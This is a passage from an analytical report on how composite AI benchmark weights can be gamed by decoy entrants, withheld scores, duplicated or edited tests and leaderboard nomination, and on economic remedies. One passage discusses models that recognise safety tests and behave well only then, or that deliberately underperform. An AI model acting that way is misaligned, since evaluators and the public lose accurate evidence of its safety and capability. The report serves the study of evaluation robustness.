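CRITIC gives more weight to benchmarks whose scores are spread out and conflict with scores on the other benchmarks. On the raw scores of the invented suite, it put model C ahead of model D by 0.642 to 0.606. Suppose D's developer now enters a decoy model, E, solely to shift the weights. E scores 0.915 on the knowledge quiz K, 0.65 on the safety test S, and zero on both the mathematics test M and the coding task G.

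| | K | M | G | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation without E | 0.011 | 0.168 | 0.170 | 0.112 |
| Standard deviation with E | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.235 | 0.100 |
| Conflict without E | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 5.39 |
| Conflict with E | 2.58 | 1.89 | 1.88 | 4.77 |
| Weight without E | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Weight with E | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

E's scores on K and S equal the averages of the other four models, so they add no spread there, while its zeros on M and G increase the spread on both. The zeros also weaken the correlation between S and M from −0.80 to −0.46, because E is bad at mathematics without being unusually safe. S loses about a third of its weight, and D overtakes C by 0.639 to 0.624, although neither model's scores have changed. E comes last with 0.233. With equal weights, or any others fixed in advance, E would not affect the other models' composites, because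 each would depend only on that model's own scores.

Even if E scored 0.10 on both M and G instead of failing completely, D would still lead by 0.003. The number of models matters more. With 40 models, ten with each of the four original sets of scores, one decoy only cuts C's lead from 0.036 to 0.025, and D's developer would need six decoys to put D first. The same decoy also doesn't work under textbook CRITIC, which rescales each row to run from 0 to 1, because the zeros stretch the range as well as the spread. C stays ahead by 0.706 to 0.668, though a different decoy might work.

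C's developer could use the same trick under a different rule, standard-deviation weighting, which puts D ahead by 0.657 to 0.614. If C's developer enters a model with average scores on K, M and G and a safety score of zero, the weight of S rises from 0.24 to 0.47 and C, which is fairly safe, leads by 0.640 to 0.609.

Under entropy weighting, the original decoy cuts the weight of S from 0.10 to 0.02. Pala (2025), in *Rank reversal on entropy-based weighting methods*, compared several measures of this kind in a simulation and found that the Gini–Simpson index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, was the most robust. Replacing entropy with this index in the same formula helps very little on the invented matrix, where the weight of S still falls from 0.11 to 0.03.

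### Irrelevant alternatives

The decoy breaks a property that voting theorists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the order of two candidates not depend on whether a third one runs. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply Arrow's impossibility theorem to suites that combine rankings instead of scores. With at least three tasks and three models, no such suite can have this property for every possible set of rankings unless a single task always determines the result or the result sometimes contradicts an order that is the same on every task.

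The mean win rate lacks this property, which is why adding two models to the invented suite could put C ahead of D. Zhang and Hardt tested 11 real suites that rank models by win rate. In each, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched the rest for the additions that would change the order most. In over half of the suites, at least one model moved by at least half the length of the ranking, which is six places in a list of 13. These are worst cases, so an ordinary new model would usually change the order much less.

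A weighted sum of scores avoids this problem as long as the weights are fixed. Computing the weights from the scores brings the problem back, because each model in the matrix then affects every other model's composite score.

In a second experiment, which is closer to weighting, Zhang and Hardt replaced part of a task's answer key with random labels. This shrinks all the gaps between models on that task in proportion, which has the same effect as cutting its weight. Among seven suites that average scores, the worst combination of these changes moved a model by 86% of the ranking on the Open LLM Leaderboard and by 33% on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These figures are extreme too, because the search could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels, which nearly removes the task. The more useful finding is that suites were easier to disturb when their tasks differed more in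 how they ranked the models, which is a concern for a suite that mixes capability with safety.

Computed weights can amplify such noise. If half of M's questions became impossible to answer correctly, every M score would halve. With fixed weights, M's contribution to the gap between D and A would also halve. With standard-deviation weights, it would fall by more than two thirds, from 0.164 to 0.050, because the smaller spread also lowers M's weight.

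### Decoys on a real leaderboard

The best data on decoys come from Chatbot Arena. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 of its votes on 55 models. They point out that the Arena's rating method behaves much like the Borda count, a voting rule that scores candidates by how many others they beat. To lift model X above model Y, someone can therefore add copies of a third model that usually beats Y but loses to X, a tactic they call strategic nomination.

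To raise each model's rank, the researchers added ten copies of whichever model helped it most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. Models just below a group of models with nearly equal scores were the easiest to move up. A reweighting designed to resist the attack cut the largest gain to eight places but raised the average slightly, to 2.8.

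The models already on the leaderboard have a similar effect without anybody planning it. The presence of a single other model raises 42% of the models by at least one place. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the strongest effect, raising six models by one to three places. Removing the same number of random votes also changes the rankings, so part of this is chance, but for 38% of the models the effect was larger than random removals could produce.

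These gains probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Each copy repeats the original model's recorded results, including any luck, whereas a genuine copy would get new votes. Hays and colleagues prove that if all voters share the same preferences, the limit on how much an added model can change another's chance of winning shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per pair. But real voters have different preferences, and some models do unusually well against particular rivals, so some of the effect should remain. Fleisig and colleagues did not try the attack on the live site, for ethical reasons. The site's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and they found that the number of manipulations an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of votes.

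Users can shift the balance of such a leaderboard without entering a model. Fleisig and colleagues added up to 10,000 comparisons in whichever language suited a model, effectively giving that language more weight. Hungarian prompts raised reka-core from 33rd to 18th place. Combining extra copies of models with chosen prompts raised one model by 45 places.

All of this evidence comes from ratings based on votes. It shows that adding entrants can change the ranking of real models, but a scheme with diagnostic weights would need its own test, because there the added entrants would affect the ranking by changing the weights.

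### Withheld results, copied tests and edited tests

A developer may not need a decoy, since withholding a result can be enough. The Benchmark Health Index rates a benchmark partly by its impact, which depends on how much of the field's estimated capability belongs to models with a published score. In the invented suite D is the strongest model and the least safe. If its developer doesn't publish the safety score, three numbers for S fall:

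- impact, from 1.00 to 0.71
- the static part of resistance to saturation, from 0.42 to 0.33
- the spread between the 90th and 10th percentiles, from 0.24 to 0.16

If A's developer withheld its score instead, the impact would stay at 1.00, because A's estimated capability is zero. So the method gives the developers of the strongest models the most influence over a test's rating, and they can use that influence without publishing anything false.

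A benchmark's author can raise its peer agreement by adding near-duplicates to the suite, because each copy counts as another benchmark that agrees with it. S agrees so poorly with K, M and G that a rule based on average agreement drops it from the suite. Adding three copies of S under new names would reverse this, raising the average Kendall's tau of S from −0.67 to 0.17 and lowering that of K, M and G from 0.44 to −0.11. With negative values set to zero, the safety tests would get all the weight and A would rank first.

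CRITIC resists this attack, but not copying in general. Adding one copy of S leaves the joint weight of the two safety tests at 0.49, because the copy also increases the conflict of K, M and G. But adding one copy of M raises the joint weight of mathematics from 0.25 to 0.35.

Benchmark authors can raise discriminability by deleting questions on which models do not differ. Suppose K has 100 questions and all four models solve 90 of them. If its author keeps only the other ten, the scores become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. K's discriminability rises from 0.005, the lowest in the suite, to 0.75, the highest, and its proportional weight rises from 0.01 to 0.46. Many authors would call this a "hard" edition and consider it good maintenance, and it may well be. But the new weight is based on ten questions, seven of which no model solves.

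The Saturation Index compares the best score with the fifth-best. Suppose the top five scores on a test of 400 questions are 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.62. The index is then 0.19. If the leading developer lists four more versions of its model, all scoring at least 0.78, the index rises to 0.98 and the test looks saturated. A developer would hardly want a test it leads to look saturated, so this change is more likely to be accidental than deliberate.

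Epoch's index estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and a benchmark's influence is inversely proportional to the square of its noise. If the scores of 20 models typically differ from a benchmark's curve by 0.05 near the middle of the scale, adding one model that misses the curve by 0.30 would cut the benchmark's influence to about 38% of its previous level. This rough figure ignores Epoch's starting assumptions about noise, which would make the drop smaller. The added model would need at least four usable scores to be included in the fit.

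The remaining diagnostics have similar openings:

| Diagnostic | Who could move it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | A model developer | Enter a very weak model to widen the gap between best and worst; E doubles M's signal, from 0.86 to 1.79 |
| Inverse error variance | A benchmark author | Add reworded copies of existing questions, which the formula counts as extra precision |
| Internal consistency | A benchmark author | Add reworded copies, which rise and fall together |
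| Item-total correlation | A benchmark author | Delete questions that disagree with the rest, even if they are the only ones on their topic |
| Capability Alignment Deviation | A benchmark author | Delete the questions that larger models fail and smaller ones pass |
| Harmony | A benchmark author | Delete the topics on which accuracy is furthest from the average |
| Contamination gain | Whoever runs the check | Choose a better or worse router for the clean condition |

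In a safety test, deleting the questions that larger models fail could remove real evidence that those models behave worse.

### Headroom that no model can earn

Several schemes give more weight to benchmarks with room for improvement. A question with a wrong answer key creates such room, because every correct answer counts as a failure. Suppose a fifth of K's questions have faulty keys, so every score on K falls by a fifth. The static part of K's resistance to saturation rises from 0.08 to 0.27, and a rule that weights benchmarks by failure rate raises K's weight from 0.06 to 0.16. The order of the models stays the same. A rule based on spread would lower K's weight, so whether an error makes a test look better depends on the diagnostic.

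Errors on this scale occur in prominent benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, models make changes to real software, and tests check the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated these in depth, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

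OpenAI describes four kinds of fault. Three can make a correct solution fail: tests that require details the instructions never mention, instructions that leave out requirements, and instructions that mislead the model. The fourth kind, tests that check too little, inflates scores by letting incomplete solutions pass.

The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so it must have passed some that were faulty. Even if it passed every task whose main fault was weak tests, it must also have passed tasks with other faults, amounting to at least 4% or 5% of the benchmark. A model may sometimes pass such a task by guessing what the test requires, or because it has seen the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects'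 commit histories, the records of past changes. A task that requires the exact class name from the original software will separate models that have seen the solution from models that haven't, which would improve the task's score on a discrimination statistic.

FrontierMath shows that even careful people can badly misjudge false headroom. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI reported that models had solved 57% of the problems. It then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but assumed an error rate of 10%, which it considered conservative, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the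 problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the digital agency Digital Applied, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly intact. If this second-hand account is right, the errors, much like the invented ones in K, would have given FrontierMath extra weight for its headroom with little effect on which model it ranked first.

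The errors in both benchmarks appear to be accidental. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of software projects, where tests were written to check one particular change, and FrontierMath's problems are difficult for anyone to verify. But an author who planted errors to inflate a benchmark's headroom would leave much the same kind of evidence.

### Who chooses the suite

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how a company might influence a benchmark. They write the weight of an item as

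weight = original weight + openness × effort × fit

where openness is how far the design process yields to outside influence, effort is what the company puts into influencing it, and fit says whether the item favours the company's models. They conclude that the incentive to influence the design grows with the openness of the process and with the rewards for a high score. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper's data concern the pay of expert evaluators, so they don't test it.

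Esposito and Zhang also observe that a company does not need to change the numerical weights. If items are either included or excluded, choosing which to include has the same effect, and so does choosing when to retire one. In the invented suite, leaving out S would put D ahead of C under any positive weights, because D beats C on the other three tests.

Whoever runs the suite can also choose the formula. *Strategic weight manipulation in multiple attribute decision making*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues, studies a decision maker who picks weights to get a desired ranking, and computes the best and worst rank each option could reach. Someone who could choose any weights for the invented suite could put A, C or D first, but could not get B above third place. A formula removes this freedom only if whoever picks it has not seen the scores. The *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making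 Methods* (2026) lists more than ten variants of CRITIC alone, so there are many formulas to choose from.

Model developers already have some say in which benchmarks people use. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. It also funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI, has exclusive access to part of it. These facts are evidence of influence but not of abuse. OpenAI gave technical reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified and then SWE-Bench Pro, and a company trying to protect a favourable benchmark probably would not publish a critical audit of it.

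### Training against weights that move

A training process can change the weights without anyone intending it. Suppose the columns of the matrix are four saved versions of one model, and a developer keeps the version with the highest composite under standard-deviation weights. If all four score 0.90 on the safety test S, it has no spread and gets no weight. If one version slips to 0.80 and the other rows stay as they are in the invented suite, the weight of S rises to only 0.11, so a gain of less than 3 points on mathematics makes up for the loss of 10 points on safety. With equal weights, the gain on mathematics would have to be 10 points.

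Selection could therefore allow safety to decline just after every version has become safe. The safety test regains some weight if the versions drift apart, but its weight stays near zero if they all decline together. Developers who update the weights during training would reward something different at each update, and a version could be selected because the other versions had changed.

Models that behave differently when they recognise a test cause a related problem. If every model recognises the safety test and behaves well during it, the scores bunch together near the top and the test looks saturated. If only some models recognise it, the scores spread out and the test appears to discriminate well, although it partly measures recognition. A model that deliberately did badly on mathematics and coding would have the same effect on the weights as the decoy E, whatever its reason. The score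 matrix can't reveal any of this, because it records only behaviour during tests.

### Whether anyone has done it

There seems to be no public record of anyone deliberately manipulating diagnostic weights, but this is fairly weak reassurance. Few prominent composites use such weights, so there has been little to gain from manipulating them. Most of the methods also look like ordinary conduct, since developers routinely release weak models and skip tests, and authors often publish harder editions of their benchmarks.

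The case that someone could change the weights by changing the diagnostics rests mainly on arithmetic. The decoy, the copied tests and the withheld safety score change the weights in a suite of four models, but their effect in a large suite is untested. Zhang and Hardt and Fleisig and colleagues ran experiments on real models, but with rankings that don't use diagnostic weights. A direct test would take little work because Zhu and colleagues have already measured how the Benchmark Health Index changes when models drop out at random. Someone could repeat that work with an adversary choosing which models to remove or add, then turn the ratings into weights and see how often the leading model changes.

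## Weights and test procedures that anticipate gaming

An evaluator who uses CRITIC or inverse-variance weighting treats the scores as given. But developers react to weights, so the evaluator can try to predict their reaction and choose the weights or test procedure accordingly. Economists have studied this problem for decades because employers face it whenever they tie pay to a measure of performance.

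### Weights that allow for the developer's response

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt an economic model with a principal, who sets the terms of a reward, and an agent, who decides how to earn it. The principal is an evaluator who publishes weights for a set of test items. The agent is a developer who then decides how much to spend on activities such as pretraining (the initial training on a large body of text), fine-tuning on worked examples, and reinforcement learning. The items are single questions in the paper, but the mathematics is the same for whole benchmarks. It uses these symbols:

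- **a** is the developer's effort on each activity.
- **y** is the score on each item.
- **A** is a table of how many points a unit of each activity adds to each item.
- **C** is the cost of effort, which rises with the square of the effort.
- **Σ** holds the variances and covariances of the random part of the scores.
- **r** is how strongly the developer dislikes risk.
- **w** is what a point on each item is worth to society.
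- **v** is the set of weights that the evaluator publishes.

The scores are y = Aa + noise, and the composite is vᵀy, the weighted sum of the scores. The developer chooses the effort that maximises

payoff = vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

The last term is the risk premium, the amount the developer would give up to be sure of the average result. The developer stops adding effort when the cost of a little more equals the points it would add to the composite, which happens at a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. The expected scores are then Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ measures improvability. The entry of M for two items is how much one item's expected score rises when the evaluator adds a unit of weight to the other. It is large when the same cheap training improves both.

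Society gains the value of the scores, minus the cost of the effort and the price of the risk:

surplus = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

At the best weights, a small change in v no longer raises this total, so Mw = (M + rΣ)v and therefore

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

For a single item with importance w, improvability x and noise variance s, the best weight is v = w × x / (x + rs). Without noise, the weight equals the item's importance. Noise lowers the weight, most of all for items that are hard to improve, because the developer then bears the risk of a noisy score for little progress.

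Suppose a point on the invented mathematics test M is worth as much as a point on the safety test S, rs is 1 for both, and mathematics is four times as easy to improve. M keeps 80% of its importance and S keeps 50%, so M would get 62% of the weight in a composite of the two. These weights may be a good guide to where effort is most productive, but a safety test can lose weight because safety is hard to improve. The formula also requires w, which nobody can compute from a score matrix.

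The model lets the evaluator decide how much a point is worth to the developer, which a real leaderboard can't do. Haupt and colleagues therefore add a version in which two identical developers compete for a fixed prize. The formula is the same except that another number replaces r. When the prize is large relative to the noise, that number is negative and noisier items get more weight instead of less, because both developers spend too much on competing and noise reduces that spending.

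### An audit of test questions

Haupt and colleagues then estimated importance, improvability and noise for the questions in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU and the harder part of ARC.

To measure importance, they used a survey of 1,500 workers about which of their tasks they would like AI to take over or help with. An AI judge linked each question to the five kinds of work activity it drew on most. By one measure, only 6% of these links went to activities where workers welcomed AI both to take over tasks and to help with them. For each of the 52 mathematics questions in a sample of 317 questions, some general-knowledge question did at least as well on both measures of importance and better on one.

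Improvability was measured by comparing versions of a 4-billion-parameter model that had received different amounts of training, and converting the extra training into dollars. Fine-tuning on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve performance on 50% of the questions, reinforcement learning was cheapest for 35%, and pretraining for 14%. Questions in the pretraining group cost a median of 29 times as much to improve on as those in the fine-tuning group.

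However, the worked examples were all mathematics problems. By this estimate, they could improve performance on a question about performing tricks with trained dogs by 10% for only $385, making it the 1,489th cheapest to improve out of about 15,000 questions. Mathematics problems can't have taught the model much about dogs, so the gain was probably either chance or practice at answering test questions. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the question's rank from 194th to 13,373rd.

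The noise estimates come from comparing eight training runs, differing only in the random seed, of a 410-million-parameter model. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible ending for a short text, was about three times as noisy as MMLU.

Haupt and colleagues did not combine the three estimates into weights. They would have needed a value for r and the full tables M and Σ, but had only separate figures for each question. Both models are also far smaller than current ones. The audit can help identify questions to examine more closely, but it can't supply the weights for a suite of frontier benchmarks.

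### Gains that are worth nothing

In this model, a point on an item has the same value however the developer obtained it. If memorising leaked questions is an easy way to raise a score, the item counts as easy to improve in M, and the formula has no term that discounts the gain for not reflecting better ability.

A small example, which is not from the paper, shows the consequences. A developer can put in real effort e and worthless effort g, such as memorising questions. The developer scores e on item 1 and e + 2g on item 2, with no noise. The cost of effort is ½e² + ½g², and each unit of real effort has a value of 1.

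| Weights on items 1 and 2 | Composite | Real effort | Worthless effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | e + g | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | e | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Equal weights lead the developer to put in one unit of real effort and one of memorising, at a cost equal to the full value of the real effort. Weights of 1 and 0 produce the same real effort and no memorising.

The formula would not give those better weights to an evaluator who values points on both items equally. Without noise, it returns v = w, so the weights are equal. Noise makes the result worse. If the noise variance times r is 1 on each item, the formula puts a weight of 0.27 on item 1 and 0.45 on item 2, because item 2 is five times as easy to improve. The developer then puts in 0.73 units of real effort and 0.91 units of worthless effort.

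The remedy is to attach the value to the effort instead of the score. With b as the value of a unit of each kind of effort, the same steps give

v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹AC⁻¹b

In the example, this gives items 1 and 2 weights of 1 and 0 without noise, and 0.45 and 0.09 with noise. Item 2 keeps a little weight when there is noise because it is a second, independent measure of real effort, so using it reduces the reliance on a single noisy measurement. A measure that responds only to memorising, such as the gap between a model's scores on old and new questions, could get a negative weight.

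This version is hard to use because the evaluator has to know how much each benchmark's score rises with effort that doesn't improve the model. Freshly written questions would help to estimate this, but writing them costs money. Still, even a rough guess that a public quiz is easier to game than a private coding task would move the weights in the right direction, which no statistic about spread or agreement can do.

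### Why a leaderboard may never settle

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies a single ranking and doesn't address weights. Each developer's model has a true quality that the other developers know but the leaderboard's designer doesn't. A developer can raise its score by training for the test, and its reward depends only on its final rank. This is a Stackelberg game because the designer commits to the rules before the developers respond.

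An equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own. Chen and colleagues prove that only one is possible, in which nobody trains for the test at all. In any equilibrium the models must stand in order of quality, so the developer in last place gains nothing from its effort and saves the cost. The developer above it then needs no effort to stay ahead, and the same reasoning applies all the way to the top. This equilibrium breaks down if, for any developer,

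cost of overtaking the next model up < reward for the higher place − reward for the current place

Suppose D is first and C second, first place is worth 10 and second place 4, and C could overtake D by spending 2. C would gain 6, which is more than it would spend, so it trains for the test. D trains to regain first place, C responds, and eventually one of them gives up. The other can then cut its spending, but this again lets its rival overtake it by spending little.

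Chen and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks generally have no equilibrium. Their theorem supports this only where the condition holds, and they don't measure what a place on a leaderboard is worth. The theorem also assumes that each developer settles on one level of effort, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which developers choose their effort at random.

The condition is plausible on crowded leaderboards, where a small gain changes the order. Chen and colleagues give saturated tests and very hard ones as examples, because scores bunch together on both. This is a reason, unrelated to measurement, to weight benchmarks by discrimination. Closing the gaps of 0.01 between neighbouring models on the quiz K probably takes much less effort than closing the gaps of 0.15 on M, so a composite that relies on M should lead to less of this racing.

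### The same training for every model before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed the remedy that Chen and colleagues examine. To correct for differences in preparation, the evaluator fine-tunes every model on the same data for that task before the test.

The procedure works because practice has diminishing returns. A model that has already seen thousands of practice examples gains little from more, so overtaking a rival becomes expensive. When overtaking costs every developer more than the next place is worth, doing no extra training is an equilibrium, and the ranking follows quality. The proof assumes that a better model scores higher after the same amount of practice, and that the extra practice a weaker model needs doesn't shrink as the target score rises.

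Chen and colleagues checked these assumptions on nine benchmarks and five sizes of one model, Qwen2.5. On WinoGrande, 18 training steps of eight examples each would be enough to change the order if the evaluator did no tuning. After 3,000 shared tuning steps, it would take 384,668 steps. The second figure is an extrapolation to more than 100 times the measured range, which ends at 3,000 steps.

How much shared training is enough depends on how differently two rival models learn. Chen and colleagues calculate that, for the pair that is hardest to separate, about four units of shared training would deter a developer willing to spend up to 1,000 units to move up. The stronger model in that pair learns about three times as fast as the weaker one. If both learned equally fast, the same formula would give 73 units. Leading models from rival companies are probably more alike than different sizes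 of Qwen2.5, so they may need the larger amount.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) provide broader evidence in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models before and after tuning. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, with increases for 274 of the 276 pairs. For the two mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84. After tuning, a single component accounted for 86% of the variance in the scores.

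This is strong evidence that uneven preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the new rankings are right, since benchmarks can agree on a wrong ranking. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the rankings after tuning may partly reflect size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks that behaved oddly during fine-tuning, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, and excluding them may favour the method.

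Higher agreement also reduces what someone could gain by manipulating the weights. If scores are normally distributed, the two values of tau correspond to correlations of about 0.73 and 0.93. If one composite counted the first of two benchmarks double and another counted the second double, the two composites would then correlate at 0.97 before tuning and 0.99 after.

Whoever picks the training data gains a new way to influence the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on four sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16% depending on the set. Many benchmarks also have no training set.

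Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question with reinforcement learning. They then train it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding it whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. The choice of the first question changed accuracy by less than 1%. Models trained on half of the test questions did almost equally well on the other half, so the gains did not come only from adapting to particular questions. Before this training, several specialised mathematics models had an average lead of 27% over their base model. Afterwards, the lead nearly vanished, though models that had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

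Both methods require permission to train the model, which developers of commercial models may not give. The methods also change what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues recommend theirs for judging what a model can achieve after adaptation, and still use ordinary tests to judge a model as released. This distinction is crucial for the safety test S, because an evaluator who trained every model to refuse harmful requests just before testing would learn how safe each could become, while the public would be using the untrained versions.

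### Drawing the test at random

Equal preparation doesn't help with abilities that the suite doesn't test. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, addresses this gap with a game in which the evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and the developer may know others, for example from its internal tests.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer prepares for that set. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed set that omits relevant tasks can guarantee the best result for society. The evaluator can instead keep its collection secret and draw one task at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer then does best to prepare for each task in proportion to how likely it thinks the evaluator is to use it. The loss to society is limited by

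loss ≤ 4 × B × distance between the developer's beliefs and real importance

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a single task. The distance is 0 if the beliefs match the tasks' real importance and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

The guarantee therefore depends on what the developer believes. An evaluator with a narrow collection of benchmarks benefits if the developer thinks the collection is broader than it is, but a developer that guesses correctly will prepare only for what the collection covers. Randomizing only the weights doesn't help if everyone knows the benchmarks, because a developer that cares about its expected score will act as if the evaluator had published the average weights.

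A single task gives a very noisy score. Drawing k tasks reduces the variance to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of scores across tasks, but the developer then learns about k tasks in every round. Suppose its beliefs are correct at the start and there are N relevant tasks in all. After t rounds, the limit on the loss is

loss ≤ 4 × B × kt / (kt + N)

With 400 relevant tasks and ten drawn per round, the fraction reaches 0.20 after ten rounds and 0.50 after 40. With two drawn per round, it reaches 0.05 after ten rounds and 0.17 after 40.

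The evaluator can counter the leak by shifting its collection towards neglected tasks, for example after users report failures. If it changes a share ρ of the collection's emphasis in each round, Truong and colleagues estimate the best number of tasks as

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

For 400 tasks, a ρ of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5 (typical of questions marked right or wrong), k is 3.4. A score from three or four such questions has a standard error of at least 0.25, which is too large to separate the invented models C and D, whose scores differ by only 0.015 under equal weights. The formula gives such a small k because it adds variance to misalignment and counts a unit of each as equally bad. An evaluator who needs a precise ranking would have to draw many more tasks and renew them faster.

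Truong and colleagues tested the design in a simulation based on 48 AI test-takers' answers to MMLU-Pro. They estimated eight skills from the answers, hid four of them from the evaluator, and used an optimisation procedure to simulate the developer. When the evaluator published a set of tasks, the result fell short of the best one for society, however many tasks the set contained. Random draws brought the result close to the best one if the developer knew of all eight skills and had enough tasks of its own. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing unless the evaluator corrected its collection of tasks. The results confirm that the mechanism works under the model's assumptions, but not that companies would respond the same way.

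Renewing a suite is slow in practice. According to Truong and colleagues, Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Secret tasks also make it harder for outsiders to check the results.

### Practical safeguards

An evaluator can also take simpler measures against particular attacks. The support for them varies a good deal:

| Measure | Attacks it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
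| Computing diagnostics on a fixed panel of models | Decoys, extra copies of models | Arithmetic |
| Freezing weights before scores arrive | Choosing a formula to suit the results; entrants that shift the weights | Arithmetic |
| Capping any one weight | Training for a single heavy benchmark | Arithmetic, with mixed results |
| Independent runs | Withheld scores, favourable settings | Measured differences between test set-ups |
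| Private questions | Memorising | Experiments with deliberate cheating; theory and simulation |
| Publishing several weightings | Any attack on one set of weights | Studies of how often rankings change, but not of gaming |

**A fixed panel** is a set of models that the evaluator chooses in advance and uses to compute all the diagnostics. If the panel consists of A, B, C and D, the decoy that put D ahead under CRITIC can no longer do so, because it gets its own composite without affecting any other model's. With a panel of last year's models, a test may still appear to discriminate well even though all the current models have mastered it. Replacing a few panel models at a time would help. The evaluator should also run the panel's tests itself, since a developer could otherwise withhold a panel member's score. Even then, benchmark authors could raise their benchmarks' weights by deleting questions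 or adding copies of a test.

Freezing the weights can mean fixing the formula or fixing the numbers. Fixing the formula stops the evaluator from picking the variant that favours a preferred model, but decoys still work. Fixing the numbers prevents both problems. It also helps during training, where the safety test lost all its weight under a spread-based rule because every saved version of the model was equally safe.

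However, developers can train for fixed, published weights until the next revision. The evaluator could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the weights first and release the weights with the results. The hash is a short code that commits the evaluator to the weights without revealing them. This approach would work for one round, if developers couldn't calculate the weights themselves.

**A cap on weights** can make the ranking easier to game. CRITIC gives S a weight of 0.49 in the invented suite, and C leads D by 0.036. If the evaluator caps every weight at 0.40 and shares out the excess in proportion, C's lead shrinks to 0.007. D then needs fewer than 2 extra points on safety to take first place, instead of just over 7. With a cap of 0.30, M and G also reach the limit, the quiz K gets the remaining 0.10, and D leads without any gaming.

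A cap on weights limits how much one benchmark can contribute to the total. If no weight exceeds 0.10 and no score can rise by more than 0.30, each benchmark can add at most 0.03, so a developer who is 0.06 behind has to train for at least two. But a benchmark author could get around the cap by splitting a test in two, so the cap should apply to groups of similar tests.

**Independent runs** deal with selective reporting, as long as the evaluator chooses the tests. They also apply the same procedure to every model, and the procedure can matter as much as the questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares how two collections of cybersecurity tests, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, rank the same ten models. The rank correlation (tau) was only 0.29 for rating software vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers, and some models moved by up to five places on the first task.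 The two collections extract and mark answers by incompatible rules, but these may not explain the whole disagreement because the questions may also differ. If a matrix mixed such procedures, a benchmark could look informative when the spread in its scores came from the marking.

When a developer tests several versions of a model and picks the one with the best score, that score may be partly luck. The evaluator can also remove this advantage by running the chosen version again on different questions and publishing only the new result.

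**Private questions** are the best-tested protection against memorising. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small models deliberately overfitted to public test data scored 86 and 89 on a translation test, where the best model on a HELM leaderboard scored 26. Keeping the questions private would prevent this, but developers could still train models on the same type of task. An evaluator who tests a commercial model through its developer's service also has to send the developer the questions, so they may not stay private for long.

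Publishing several weightings reduces the reward for manipulating any one of them. In the invented suite, D leads under equal weights, but some weightings put C first even if every weight must lie between 0.20 and 0.30. An honest report would call C and D tied and say that C beats B under any positive weights, because C scores higher than B on all four tests. *BenchScope* found similar sensitivity at the top of a real ranking. But each additional weighting gives some developer another first place to advertise. An evaluator can limit this by agreeing on the range of acceptable weights before the scores arrive and declaring a winner only if the same model leads throughout that range.
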